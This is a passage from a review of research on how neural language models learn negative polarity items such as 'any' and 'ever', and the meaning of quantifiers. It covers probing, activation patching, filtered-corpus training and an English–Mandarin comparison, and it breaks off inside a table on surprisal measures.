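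The LSTM can evidently form the category without NPIs, but it might not use the category to predict them. To check this, Jumelet and colleagues compared the probe with the LSTM's output layer. The output layer gives each word w the score u_w · h + b_w, where h is the hidden state, u_w is the word's output weights and b_w is a constant. The probe's score is d · h plus a constant, where d is the probe's weights. Since u_w and d have the same number of dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them measures how similar they are:

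cos(u_w, d) = (u_w · d) / (|u_w| |d|)

They ranked the LSTM's 50,000 words by this similarity. Eleven NPIs, including "any", "ever" and "yet", had a median rank of 9, compared with about 25,000 expected by chance. Adding a small multiple of d to the hidden state changes a word's score in proportion to u_w · d, so it would raise the scores of most of these NPIs more than those of nearly all other words, apart from differences in the length of the weight vectors. The output layer therefore uses the information the probe found.

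The last step tests whether the networks only memorize which licensors and NPIs occur together. For each environment, Jumelet and colleagues removed the sentences in which an NPI follows a licensor of that kind, then trained three LSTMs on the remaining text. For adverbs, they removed sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" and kept sentences like "Mary rarely ate cookies". A network that only memorized word pairs would then have no basis for predicting "any" after "rarely". The table compares these LSTMs with those trained on the full text. "NPI test" is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the LSTM gave the NPI a higher probability in the licensed context. The ranks come from probes trained on one environment each.

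| Environment | Held-out probe, full text | Held-out probe, no NPIs in the text | NPI test, full text | NPI test, no NPIs in this environment | Median rank, full text | Median rank, no NPIs in this environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 97% | 94% | 93% | 89% | 16 | 622 |
| "Only" | 94% | 95% | 84% | 74% | 449 | 1,418 |
| Adverbs | 93% | 88% | 88% | 81% | 14 | 35 |
| Embedded questions | 93% | 89% | 85% | 83% | 82 | 297 |
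| "Not" | 91% | 86% | 82% | 69% | 28 | 1,152 |
| Conditionals | 81% | 89% | 80% | 65% | 1,121 | 6,634 |
| Simple questions | 80% | 78% | 72% | 68% | 14,124 | 28,670 |
| Quantifiers | 78% | 77% | 79% | 69% | 206 | 1,509 |
| Superlatives | 66% | 57% | 76% | 72% | 1,248 | 3,288 |

Every score on the NPI test stayed above the 50% expected by chance, so the LSTMs extended licensing to environments in which they had never seen an NPI. Jumelet and colleagues call the drops slight, which is fair for "no" and embedded questions, but for conditionals half of the advantage over chance disappeared. How much an LSTM relies on stored pairs seems to depend on the licensor.

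Simple questions may rank poorly because of the sentences used. The probe has to distinguish "Did the boy" from "The boy did", and it can do so from whether the last word is a noun or an auxiliary verb, which has little to do with NPIs.

Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the LSTMs learned which inferences these contexts allow or some other property that the contexts share. We can't tell from their sentences, because the contexts they label downward-entailing are exactly the ones that license NPIs. They count questions and "only" as downward-entailing, although neither passes the ordinary test. The probe therefore detects licensing contexts, and the entailment account is one explanation of what unites them. Another is that licensors share other neighbouring words. The filtered text still contained expressions like "a bit", which Jumelet and colleagues kept because such expressions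 are only sometimes NPIs.

### Scope or clause

This probe concerns what kind of licensor came before the NPI. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2023) investigated whether two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa also represent how far the licensor's scope extends. The 2018 scope classifier had labelled words as inside or outside the scope. Kletz and colleagues instead gave classifiers the vector of one randomly chosen word. One classifier predicted whether the rest of the sentence contained "not", and another predicted whether a masked word elsewhere in the sentence had been an NPI like "any" or a counterpart like "some". If a network represents scope, the classifiers should predict more accurately from words inside the scope than from words outside it.

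Kletz and colleagues' test set has about 34,000 natural sentences in which "not" licenses an NPI, such as "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave". The negation's scope is the clause "I don't know anyone here", but an NPI can appear only after "don't". "I see" and "I must leave" are outside the scope. Words outside the scope also tend to be further from "not", so the researchers compared only words at the same distance from it.

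Probes were more accurate on words inside the scope, by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points for the presence of "not". For the masked word, the advantage was 8.7 points in the larger RoBERTa and 7.4 in the smaller BERT, but only 3.1 and 1.4 in the other two networks. The subject "I" also showed an advantage, although "any" can't normally appear in that position, so the pattern fits the scope of negation better than the narrower zone where NPIs are acceptable.

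Kletz and colleagues then repeated the first test in the larger RoBERTa with "often", "big", "house" and "wrote" in place of "not". None of these words has a scope like that of negation. Yet the classifier still detected them better from a word in the same clause than from one outside it. The difference was 5.5 points for "often", 1.1 for "big", 4.7 for "house" and 3.3 for "wrote", compared with 2.6 for "not". They conclude that knowledge of negation scope may be just a special case of knowledge of clause boundaries.

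They ran this control only for the presence of a word, and it would not fully explain the 8.7 points for the masked NPI. But the masked NPI in these sentences is always in the same clause as "not", so a word inside the scope of "not" also shares a clause with the mask. This could make that word's vector more informative about the masked NPI even if the model does not represent scope.

### From reading a state to changing it

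A probe can show that a state carries information that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it, as Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) stress in *CausalGym*. A more powerful probe may compute more of the answer itself. Kletz and colleagues' classifiers have two hidden layers, so they can combine pieces of information that BERT never combines. Jumelet and colleagues' probe is less open to this objection because it is linear and they compared it with the output weights, but they did not change the hidden state and observe the effect.

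Activation patching does this in three steps:

1. Run the model on "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", after which "any" is acceptable, and store its internal states.
2. Run it on "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed", but replace the state at one position and layer with the stored one.
3. Check whether "any" has become more probable as the next word.

If the prediction has changed, that state carries something that affects it. Arora and colleagues refined this method by replacing only the part of the state that lies along one direction. In Pythia 1B, the information about "no" moves through the sentence in stages. It reaches "that" in the early layers, "has" in the middle layers, and "landed" in the later layers, from which the model predicts "any". The intermediate stops appeared during training. At step 1,000 the information went straight from "no" to the last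 word. By step 2,000 it also passed through "has", and by step 3,000 through "that". In Paape's experiments with a slightly larger Pythia model, NPIs after a misplaced "no" were most common at around step 1,000, so the direct route may be less accurate.

Interventions can mislead as well. Distributed alignment search, which had the largest effects in Arora and colleagues' comparison, learns the direction that best changes the output in the intended way. When they replaced the expected next words with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", it still found effective directions. Across all their tasks, the learned directions had an average effect of 10.74 in Pythia 1B, compared with 3.66 for the directions of linear probes. After Arora and colleagues subtracted the effect on the arbitrary words, the probe directions had the larger average, 4.24 compared with 3.34.

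Even a genuine effect doesn't show what the state represents. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, looked for the part of a state that represents whether a claim is negated. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", a model has to judge "John visited PlaceA" false. Patching could change "false" to "true" whether the patched part stores the claim's negation or only the answer. To distinguish the two, they also patched from a prompt that gives "John visited PlaceA" and has the model judge "John did not visit PlaceA". The answer is still "false", but the claim is now negated. Copying the negation should therefore change the original answer to "true", while copying the answer should leave it at "false". Doan and colleagues report the lowest score across several such controls, 88.1% for Qwen3-8B and 77.0% for Phi-4 Mini.

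### Different components for different licensors

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used plain activation patching, which involves no training, to test whether eight licensing constructions rely on the same parts of a transformer. The constructions overlap with Warstadt and colleagues' nine environments but leave out "not" and the adverbs. Kumon and Yanaka also tested seven filler-gap constructions for comparison. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the filler "who" is understood as the object of "liked". This leaves a gap after the verb, so the sentence can end there. "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object, such as "her".

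They patched the outputs of individual attention heads, which move information between words, and of the MLP blocks, which process each word's state separately. Their measure adapts one from Arora and colleagues, who had compared the probabilities of "any" and "some" in the same context. Whether "any" is acceptable hardly depends on which other words could take its place, so Kumon and Yanaka compared the probability of the NPI alone in two contexts:

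odds = log [ P(NPI | L) / P(NPI | U) × P(NPI | U, patched from L) / P(NPI | L, patched from U) ]

L is a context with a licensor, such as "No student has liked", and U is its counterpart without one, "The student has liked". The score is an average over many such pairs. Suppose the probability of "any" is 0.04 in L and 0.005 in U, a ratio of 8. Three imaginary components would then score as follows.

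| Component | P("any") in U, patched from L | P("any") in L, patched from U | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | 0.005 | 0.04 | ln (8 × ⅛) = 0 |
| Carries part of the information | 0.02 | 0.01 | ln (8 × 2) = 2.8 |
| Carries all of it | 0.04 | 0.005 | ln (8 × 8) = 4.2 |

In the filler-gap sentences, the same three attention heads of Pythia 1B had high scores across constructions. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the output of these heads by up to 1.5, the model's scores rose on most of BLiMP's filler-gap sets, unless they were already close to the maximum. Scores also improved on BLiMP's NPI and quantifier sets and on agreement across a distractor, so the heads may handle structural dependencies in general.

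When Kumon and Yanaka patched the NPI constructions, however, they found no such common pattern. With "no", the information reached the last word in earlier layers than with other licensors. Conditionals and superlatives differed in which attention and MLP blocks scored highest at the last word. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that Pythia has no single licensing mechanism of the kind Jumelet and colleagues describe. They report NPI results only for Pythia 1B, and their results for larger Pythia models and Gemma 3 concern filler-gap sentences.

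Differences between the models could explain some of the disagreement. A two-layer LSTM has to carry all its information about earlier words in a fixed-size state, which favours encoding different licensors in a common format. In a transformer, different attention heads can retrieve the information from different licensors.

Jumelet and colleagues also asked whether the states from which the LSTM predicts an NPI have something in common, while Kumon and Yanaka asked which components produce such states. Several components could write the same information into a transformer's final state, in which case both findings would be right. Kumon and Yanaka point out that different sets of heads can lead to similar states. One could test this by patching the direction that carries licensing by "no" into a conditional.

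Five of the seven filler-gap constructions introduce the gap with "who" or a similar word, whereas "no", "if" and "fastest" have no form in common, so some divergence in the early layers would be natural even if the model later treated these three words alike. The highest possible score also depends on how strongly the licensor favors "any". If "any" were only twice as probable in L as in U, a component that carried all the information would score ln (2 × 2) = 1.4 instead of 4.2. Differences in licensing strength could therefore explain some of the variation between NPI constructions, but not why different layers have the highest scores.

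Two studies of BLiMP's sets suggest that this distinction between components and directions matters beyond NPIs. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models and identified the 1% of units (single coordinates of the internal state) that responded most differently to the good and bad sentences of each set. Pairs of sets on determiner-noun agreement shared 69% of these units on average, while the quantifier sets shared hardly any. The low overlap is not very surprising, because two of the four quantifier sets concern "there is" and two concern "at least" and "at most", and linguists explain these restrictions differently. Switching off a set's units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units.

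Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked instead for a direction, which can draw on every unit. They subtracted the average state for bad sentences from the average state for good ones in one BLiMP set, and used the difference to classify the sentences of another set. Over 25 models, about 56% of these probes did clearly better than chance, and leaving out transfers within the same area of grammar hardly changed the proportion. So models seem to have a general signal that something in a sentence is wrong, even though different units respond to different errors. This signal might help explain how Warstadt and colleagues' acceptability classifiers transferred between environments, but it can't explain Jumelet and colleagues' result, because their probe reads the state before the NPI, when nothing has gone wrong yet.

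### English "any" and Mandarin *shénme*

The theories agree about the right answer in nearly every context in these experiments. Comparing two languages with different rules makes it possible to tell the theories apart. Tang (2026), in *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, compared "any" with the Mandarin word *shénme* (什么), which means "what" in a question but can mean "something" in certain other contexts. According to the literature that Tang follows, "any" needs a downward-entailing context, at least in Strawson's sense, while *shénme* needs a nonveridical one. The study has 21 contexts in four groups.

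| Contexts | English example | "Any" | *Shénme* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement, and six adverbs such as "indeed" and "secretly" | Tom secretly bought anything | no | no |
| Negation, yes-no question, conditional | Tom didn't buy anything | yes | yes |
| Eight expressions of possibility, necessity or hearsay | Perhaps Tom bought anything | no | yes |
| "Only", "the first to", "regret" | Only Tom bought anything | yes | no |

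A model that applied the English rule to Mandarin would reject *shénme* after "perhaps" and accept it after "only". Tang put 48 sentence frames into each context, half with a thing as the object and half with a person ("anyone", or *shéi*, "who"). Most of the sentences continue with "and then went home", because without a continuation the Mandarin for "Zhang Wei bought *shénme* yesterday" is a grammatical question.

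The score is a difference between differences. LP is the log probability of a whole sentence, T is the version with the polarity item, and C is the same sentence with "those things" or "those people" instead. For frame f and context c,

DiD(f, c) = [LP(T) − LP(C)] in context c − [LP(T) − LP(C)] in the plain statement

The first subtraction removes whatever makes both versions unlikely, such as an odd frame. The second removes the model's general preference between the two objects. Tang then divides the average for each context by the average for negation:

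L(c) = mean DiD(c) / mean DiD(negation)

Suppose that "anything" is 4 units less probable than "those things" in the plain statement, 2 units more probable under negation, and 3.7 units less probable after "perhaps". The DiD is 2 − (−4) = 6 for negation and −3.7 − (−4) = 0.3 for "perhaps", so L is 1 for negation and 0.05 for "perhaps".

Tang registered the criteria before running the main study on twelve models from the Qwen, Llama, GLM and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. A model counted only if negation and questions clearly raised the probability of the polarity item in both languages. Eleven models passed. Qwen3-8B failed because negation barely changed its Mandarin scores, so dividing by that effect would be meaningless. The table gives the average L of the eleven models, with the range in brackets.

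| Context | Mandarin | English |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility ("perhaps") | 0.78 (0.52 to 1.19) | 0.00 (−0.16 to 0.13) |
| Necessity ("surely") | 0.67 (0.42 to 1.08) | −0.03 (−0.26 to 0.07) |
| Hearsay ("apparently") | 1.53 (0.90 to 2.33) | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.15) |
| "Only" | 0.30 (−0.33 to 0.73) | 0.35 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| "The first to" | 0.35 (−0.33 to 1.08) | 0.54 (0.45 to 0.72) |
| "Regret" | 0.13 (−0.56 to 0.86) | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.38) |

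In the first three rows, all eleven models behave as the theory predicts. Adverbs like "indeed" and "secretly" had reliably weaker effects on *shénme*, so adding just any word before the verb isn't enough to produce the same effect. The difference between the languages also kept its sign when Tang replaced "those things" with "something" as the control. An exploratory run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave the same result.

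These models clearly don't apply the English rule to Mandarin. It is less certain that they follow nonveridicality as a general property. Tang used eight ordinary expressions, and a model could have learned from Mandarin text that each one goes with *shénme*. Ruling this out would require training a model on text with such sentences removed, as Jumelet and colleagues did for English.

The English half of the prediction was less successful. Tang required half the models to favour "any" over *shénme* by a reliable margin in at least two of the last three contexts, but only three of the eleven did. Still, "the first to" and "regret" reliably raised the probability of "any" in all eleven models, and "only" did in ten. These effects were weak compared with that of negation, and many models also made *shénme* somewhat more likely in the same contexts. GPT-2 passed nearly all of BLiMP's pairs with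 "only" and "even", but those pairs don't reveal this weakness because a licensor needs only a small effect to pass.

Tang suggests that these uses of "any" are rare in text and harder to learn because they depend on a presupposition. The 32-billion-weight model was no better at them than the smaller models in its family. But when Tang gave the models two sentences and asked which was more natural, most of the eight that passed a similar initial check showed both halves of the pattern. All eight showed a reliable English advantage for "only", seven for "the first to" and six for "regret". Sentence probabilities may therefore understate what these models have learned about "any".

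For Mandarin, the last three contexts may not have a right answer. The only human judge, a native speaker who is also an author of the study, accepted almost all of the 168 sentences they rated, including those with "only". Three language models used as raters were stricter, giving *shénme* averages of 2.5, 1.9 and 2.8 out of 5 in these contexts, compared with about 4 for "any". Of 11 sentences that all three models had rated 2 or lower, the native speaker accepted 8 once a context made clear that *shéi* or *shénme* referred to a particular person or thing. A model that accepts *shénme* to some degree after "only" may therefore be right. The language models' ratings can't settle this, because the raters may share the biases of the models being tested. No one has yet done a study with ordinary speakers of both languages.

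### Removing a licensing direction

Models that behave differently in two languages could still share some of the machinery. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found that a direction for negation extracted from sentences in one language can add or remove negation in another. Tang asked whether licensing is shared in the same way, using a procedure in three steps:

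1. For each language, average the model's state just before the object in negated sentences, questions and conditionals. Subtract the average for contexts that license neither item. The result, scaled to length 1, is the licensing direction u.
2. Remove that direction from every state h, at every layer and word: h ← h − (h · u) u.
3. Compute how much of the licensing effect has gone: R = 1 − DiD after removal / DiD before.

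Removing the English direction reduced the effect of English negation in all eleven models, by 21% to 76%, and always by more than removing nearly any random direction did. It also reduced the effect of "only", "the first to" and "regret" in eight models, although Tang had not used those contexts to compute the direction. This bears on Kumon and Yanaka's disagreement with Jumelet and colleagues, because it shows that in most of these transformers, licensors as different as "not" and "regret" affect "any" partly through a common direction, whichever components put the information there. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the three contexts have small effects to begin with, so the percentage removed is imprecise.

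The English direction affected Mandarin negation in only four models, and the "perhaps" group also in four. This doesn't establish that the models use a separate system for Mandarin, because in four of the five Qwen2.5 models even the Mandarin direction had no detectable effect on Mandarin licensing. The method had failed to find whatever those models use. Among the seven models where the Mandarin direction did have an effect, the English direction met Tang's criteria for a shared signal in only one, the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B.

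Tang also changed the measure after looking at the first model. Tang had planned to score only the object, but *shénme* isn't surprising there, since the sentence could still turn out to be a question. The revised measure also includes the continuation. With the original measure, four models had no Mandarin effect to remove, and there was no consistent pattern across the other seven.

Adding each direction to plain statements gave some evidence that the English and Mandarin directions overlap. The English direction made "any" more probable in ten models, and the Mandarin direction did so in nine. Tang suggests that both contain something generic, such as negation, that makes "any" more probable. Neither direction often made *shénme* more probable, not even the Mandarin one.

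## Effects of training data and of the individual item

Most tests of English NPIs use "any" or "ever", which are acceptable in more contexts than almost any other English NPI. A model could pass these tests without having learned that other NPIs are more restricted. Researchers can check for this by testing a wider range of NPIs. They can also change a model's training text to find out which sentences it needs in order to learn where NPIs are acceptable.

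### Eight NPIs in nine contexts

*NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy* (DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) crosses eight NPIs with nine licensing contexts. One of the NPIs is "exactly", as in "None of the students have exactly been getting good grades", an ironic way of saying that the grades are poor. "Exactly" has this use only with negation, so "\*I wonder whether the students have exactly been getting good grades" is unacceptable, although "ever" is fine after "I wonder whether".

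DeCarlo and colleagues put openings such as "No", "Only" and "I wonder whether the" in front of sentences like "laws have done any harm", and measured how much each opening raised the log probability of the NPI compared with the plain statement. They then correlated these increases with yes-or-no judgments of which combinations are acceptable. The judgments come from a survey by the linguist Jack Hoeksema, which the team checked against their own intuitions. The 89 models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. They were masked models like BERT, left-to-right models, and T5 models, which read a text with a gap and generate the missing words.

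In DeCarlo and colleagues' regression over all the models, NPIs with more licensing contexts had higher correlations (β = 0.196), as did larger models (β = 0.230). When they analysed the three kinds of model separately, both effects held only for T5. Güven and colleagues cite the study for the opposite conclusion, that models learn an NPI better if it is restricted to negation. That is true of "exactly" but not of restricted NPIs in general. The table gives the level of four NPIs in each ranking, with 1 the best. NPIs on different levels don't always differ reliably.

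| NPI | Contexts that license it | Masked models | Left-to-right models | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ever" | 9 of 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "any" (as in "any harm") | 9 of 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| "anymore" | 2 of 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| "exactly" | 1 of 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

DeCarlo and colleagues suggest that "exactly" may be easy because a model has to learn only one context for it, whereas the distribution of "any" is more complicated. But the measure may also favour "exactly". Suppose a model treats all NPIs alike, raising their log probability by 4 after a negation and by 1 in each of the other eight contexts. If it were tested on one sentence per context, plus a plain statement as an unacceptable case, its correlation would be 0.95 for "exactly", 0.66 for "anymore" and 0.41 for "any". The plain statement is needed because "any" is acceptable in all nine contexts, which leaves no unacceptable case for comparison.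 The left-to-right models rank these three NPIs in the same order, so their good result on "exactly" is weak evidence that they know how restricted it is.

"Ever" doesn't fit this explanation. The imaginary model would also score 0.41 on it, but the real models do best on it. They must respond to "ever" more evenly across contexts than to "any", perhaps because "any" also has its free-choice use.

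### Learning one context with the help of others

If a network represents what "if" and "rarely" have in common, training on sentences with "if" should help it learn about "rarely". Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2021), in *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, tested this by treating each of Warstadt and colleagues' nine environments as a separate task. They trained LSTMs of the 2018 design on Wikipedia and saved them every 100 batches. At each save, they measured how often the LSTM gave an NPI a higher probability in the licensed context than in the unlicensed one.

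Weber and colleagues first counted how many examples of a context an LSTM had been trained on by the time it reached 95% of its final accuracy on that context. LSTMs needed fewer examples of the rarer contexts (r = 0.89 between frequency and examples needed). This would happen if the LSTM learned all nine contexts at about the same time, because in 100,000 training sentences an NPI appears in a simple question about 10 times and under "not" about 712 times. But Weber and colleagues point out that the rare contexts could benefit from a better grasp of English in general rather than from the other licensors.

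To separate the two, they made nine versions of the training text. Each kept the NPIs of a single context and replaced the sentences with NPIs in the other eight contexts with neutral sentences of the same length. They then compared the learning curves:

area between curves = Σₜ [accuracy with all contextsₜ − accuracy with one contextₜ]

The sum covers the saved checkpoints until both LSTMs reach 95% of their final accuracy. A positive area means the other contexts helped. For seven of the nine contexts, the LSTM that was trained on all nine learned faster and ended with higher accuracy. Rarer contexts benefited more, and the correlation between frequency and benefit had a magnitude of 0.76.

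The LSTMs trained with a single context usually levelled off at a lower accuracy, even as they kept seeing new examples. Weber and colleagues therefore think variety helps a network distinguish what licensors share from what is peculiar to one of them. But the amount of evidence also differed greatly. The version for simple questions kept less than 1% of the licensed NPIs, so the LSTM had far less opportunity to learn about "any" and "ever" themselves. A better test of variety would compare two training texts with the same number of NPIs, one with a single context and one with several.

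### Removing the direct evidence

Jumelet and colleagues did the reverse. They removed the NPIs from one context and kept the rest, and their LSTMs still scored above chance on that context. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) extended this method, filtered-corpus training, to fifteen phenomena in BLiMP. For each one, they removed the sentences that directly show the construction and trained LSTMs and transformers on the remaining text. Three filters concern NPIs and two quantifiers. The table gives the share of sentences each filter removes and the accuracy of the transformers trained on the unfiltered text.

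| What the filter removes | Share of sentences | Accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| "Only" before an NPI | 0.09% | 83.0% |
| "Not", "n't" or "cannot" before an NPI | 0.52% | 73.2% |
| Questions with an NPI | 0.01% | 33.3% |
| "There is" or "there are" with a quantifier such as "many" or "all" | 1.17% | 95.9% |
| Comparatives and superlatives in objects and similar phrases, such as "more than five forks" | 7.23% | 70.1% |

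The study is also a chapter of Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). Filtering lowered accuracy on most phenomena only slightly, and the models generally stayed well above chance on constructions the filter had removed. The transformers had lower perplexity than the LSTMs, but the LSTMs generalized just as well. The thesis concludes that models can learn a construction from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that are informative about it but don't contain it. For "only", this evidence could be sentences with "only" and no NPI, together with sentences in which other words license "ever".

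According to the thesis, it is less clear what the indirect evidence would be for "at least" and "at most". The filter leaves in some related sentences, such as "At least five men left", because it ignores comparatives and superlatives in subjects. We can't learn much about NPIs from the question filter, because the transformers preferred the bad sentence in two thirds of the corresponding pairs even without it.

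In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) suggest that leftover word associations may keep the filtered models' accuracy modestly above chance. They cite Oba and colleagues (2024), who inserted made-up words into the training text. Models learned how to use such a word from sentences that showed the construction directly, as in "⟨word⟩ loves herself", but not from indirect examples. Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the filtering on a much larger scale, up to 5.6 billion tokens, for NPIs and for quantifiers after "there is". They used the results to check influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a model's behaviour. The sentences these methods selected were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction.

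Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find the indirect evidence. They trained five transformers on the text and filters of Patil and colleagues. For each phenomenon, they selected the 60,000 sentences (about 2.5% of the text) that most supported the right preferences and that the filter would not have removed. Then they retrained the transformers either without those sentences or without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

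For all fifteen phenomena, removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, by a median of about 12 points. For NPIs with "only", where accuracy started at 82%, the extra drop was 42 points. Dai and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a construction can be fragile even when the score is good.

But a transformer that had merely lost the connection between "only" and "ever" should score about 50%, and a drop of that size takes the score to roughly 40%. Removing the sentences must also have affected something else, such as which words are likely to follow "only" and "even", since the score covers every word after the first. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that when a model hasn't learned a phenomenon well, removing sentences may shift its preferences about BLiMP's templates. The two quantifier phenomena shared only 5.0% of their selected sentences, slightly less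 than the average for unrelated phenomena. This fits Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that BLiMP's quantifier sets share hardly any units inside a network.

### Child-sized training text

According to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), a child hears about 10 million words in the first two to five years and has received about 100 million by age 12. The experiments above used roughly 90 million words of Wikipedia text, which is close to the amount a child has received by age 12, though most children hear a different kind of language.

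In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on more realistic material, including BabyView (transcripts of recordings from children's everyday lives) and TinyDialogues (computer-generated conversations for an imaginary two-year-old). They tested the models on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs for 13 grammatical phenomena, and reported NPIs and quantifiers separately.

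Training on only 25,000 words of BabyView raised the models' accuracy by 29.5 points on NPIs, 14.4 points on quantifiers and 0.1 points on subject-verb agreement. By the estimate above, 25,000 words is two to five days of a child's input, and a model is very unlikely to learn NPI licensing from so little while learning nothing about agreement. The gain more likely comes from preferences for particular words or short sequences, and Feng and Frank warn against taking it as evidence that the models learned general rules.

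Among models trained on 800,000 to 3.2 million words, those trained on BabyView scored about 32 points higher on NPIs than those trained on the same amount of TinyDialogues, but the TinyDialogues models did better on quantifiers. The NPI advantage came mainly from pairs that contrast "only" with "even". Short word sequences don't explain it, because 5-gram models scored 13.9 points lower on NPIs when trained on BabyView than when trained on TinyDialogues. Feng and Frank also say that the frequency of licensors doesn't explain it, but they couldn't test this properly because frequency barely varied across the relevant test items.

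Children seem to learn the basic pattern before they start school. In an experiment by O'Leary and Crain (1994), English-speaking four- and five-year-olds used "any" when they corrected a puppet with a negative sentence, but avoided it in positive sentences. Children of that age have heard roughly 8 to 25 million words. The monolingual models that Güven and colleagues tracked were trained on a similar amount of text, about 20 million words, but went through it ten times. They had mostly stopped improving on natural NPI sentences before training ended.

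The comparison covers only the easy cases. A child can produce "any" after "didn't" without knowing what "didn't" has in common with "only" or "every". And a model that scores the better of two sentences higher may still sometimes produce the worse one, which the children in the experiment avoided.

### Frequency or complexity

Models could be slow to learn some parts of NPI licensing because the relevant sentences are rare or because the rule is complex. In DeCarlo and colleagues' study, models agreed better with human judgments on more frequent contexts (β = 0.210). Models did best overall on conditionals, which were also the most frequent context, with 1,960 examples in two collections of parsed text, compared with 142 for "only". But left-to-right models had a correlation near zero for sentences like "I wonder which laws have done any harm", although that context was the second most frequent.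 DeCarlo and colleagues also suggest that models do well on conditionals because the word "if" makes them easy to recognize.

The figures from Weber and colleagues allow a more direct comparison because they come from the LSTMs' training text and count only sentences in which the context licenses an NPI.

| Context | NPI sentences per 100,000 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 10 | 62% |
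| Adverbs ("rarely", "hardly") | 23 | 92% |
| Embedded questions | 25 | 88% |
| Superlatives | 32 | 78% |
| "Only" | 85 | 86% |
| Conditionals | 127 | 82% |
| Quantifiers | 179 | 86% |
| "No" | 218 | 92% |
| "Not" | 712 | 85% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.2. Simple questions are the rarest context and have the lowest accuracy, but adverbs are nearly as rare and tie for the highest. As with BERT, simple questions may be hard because only word order marks them. Superlatives, which also score low, have a different form for every adjective. Conditionals don't fit this explanation, since the LSTMs got only 82% on them even though "if" is a clear signal.

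Frequency may predict so little partly because learning one context helps a model learn others, so it doesn't have to learn a rare context from that context's examples alone. It is also hard to say which rules are complex. Güven and colleagues calculated licensing entropy, one measure of an NPI's complexity, but it predicted accuracy poorly. A better test would adapt Oba and colleagues' method by adding made-up NPIs to the training text. Researchers could then give two of these words the same number of examples but different numbers of licensors, or the same licensors but different numbers of examples.

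## Quantifier meaning in prediction and inference

A model could learn that "ever" often follows "few" without learning what "few" means. To test for the meaning, researchers look at how a quantifier affects the rest of the sentence. The word "mail" should be less likely after "few postmen carry" than after "most postmen carry". And someone who accepts "Few dogs moved" should also accept "Few dogs ran".

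### How people read "most" and "few"

The best-known prediction tests take their sentences from an experiment on the brain. Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas (2010) used 120 short phrases, such as "postmen carry", and completed each with a typical word ("mail") or an atypical one ("oil"). They put a quantifier before each phrase, either one like "most" or "almost all", or one like "few" or "almost no".

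They measured the N400, a negative deflection in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is smaller when the context makes the word easier to process. If readers apply the quantifier immediately, "mail" should be easy after "most" and hard after "few", and "oil" should show the opposite pattern.

Readers showed only half of this pattern. According to Freunberger and Nieuwland (2016), in *Incremental comprehension of spoken quantifier sentences*, typical words produced a smaller N400 after "most" than after "few", but atypical words produced the same N400 after both. Yet when participants rated the finished sentences, they judged the atypical word more plausible than the typical one after "few". They understood the quantifier, but it only partly affected what they expected while reading.

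A helpful context can change this. Urbach and colleagues (2015) put "Alex was an unusual toddler" before sentences like "Few children prefer vegetables". The N400 then followed plausibility after both kinds of quantifier, though only when participants didn't have to rate the sentences.

Freunberger and Nieuwland played people recordings of sentences like "Practically no postmen prefer delivering mail when the weather is bad". Words that made the sentence false produced a larger N400 than words that made it true, by about 0.5 microvolts after "practically all" and 1.0 after "practically no". When Nieuwland earlier showed people the same sentences one word at a time, this effect appeared with both quantifiers only if the word was fairly predictable. Speech may help because its rhythm and pronunciation give listeners early information about the next word.

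People's expectations while reading are therefore a lower standard than their considered judgments. A model that gives "mail" a lower probability after "few", but still a higher one than "oil", could be doing about as well as readers do at first.

### Do larger models understand "few" less well?

James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen (2023) tested five families of language models on the 960 sentences. The models had between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and included GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, an early assistant version of GPT-3. A model passed a "most" item if it gave the typical word a higher probability than the atypical one, and a "few" item if it did the reverse.

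All the models had trouble with "few", and the larger ones did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. In Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, Michaelov said that the larger models had learned more about which words belong together, such as "squirrels" and "nuts", and that this knowledge favours the typical word whatever the quantifier. Michaelov thought they probably hadn't become less able to take account of the quantifier.

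In *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2023) reanalysed the same probabilities and argued that the measure was at fault. The example below uses invented surprisals, in bits, for a small model that ignores quantifiers and a large one that responds to them.

| Context | Small model, "mail" | Small model, "oil" | Large model, "mail" | Large model, "oil" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
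| Postmen carry | 11.5 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Most postmen carry | 11.5 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
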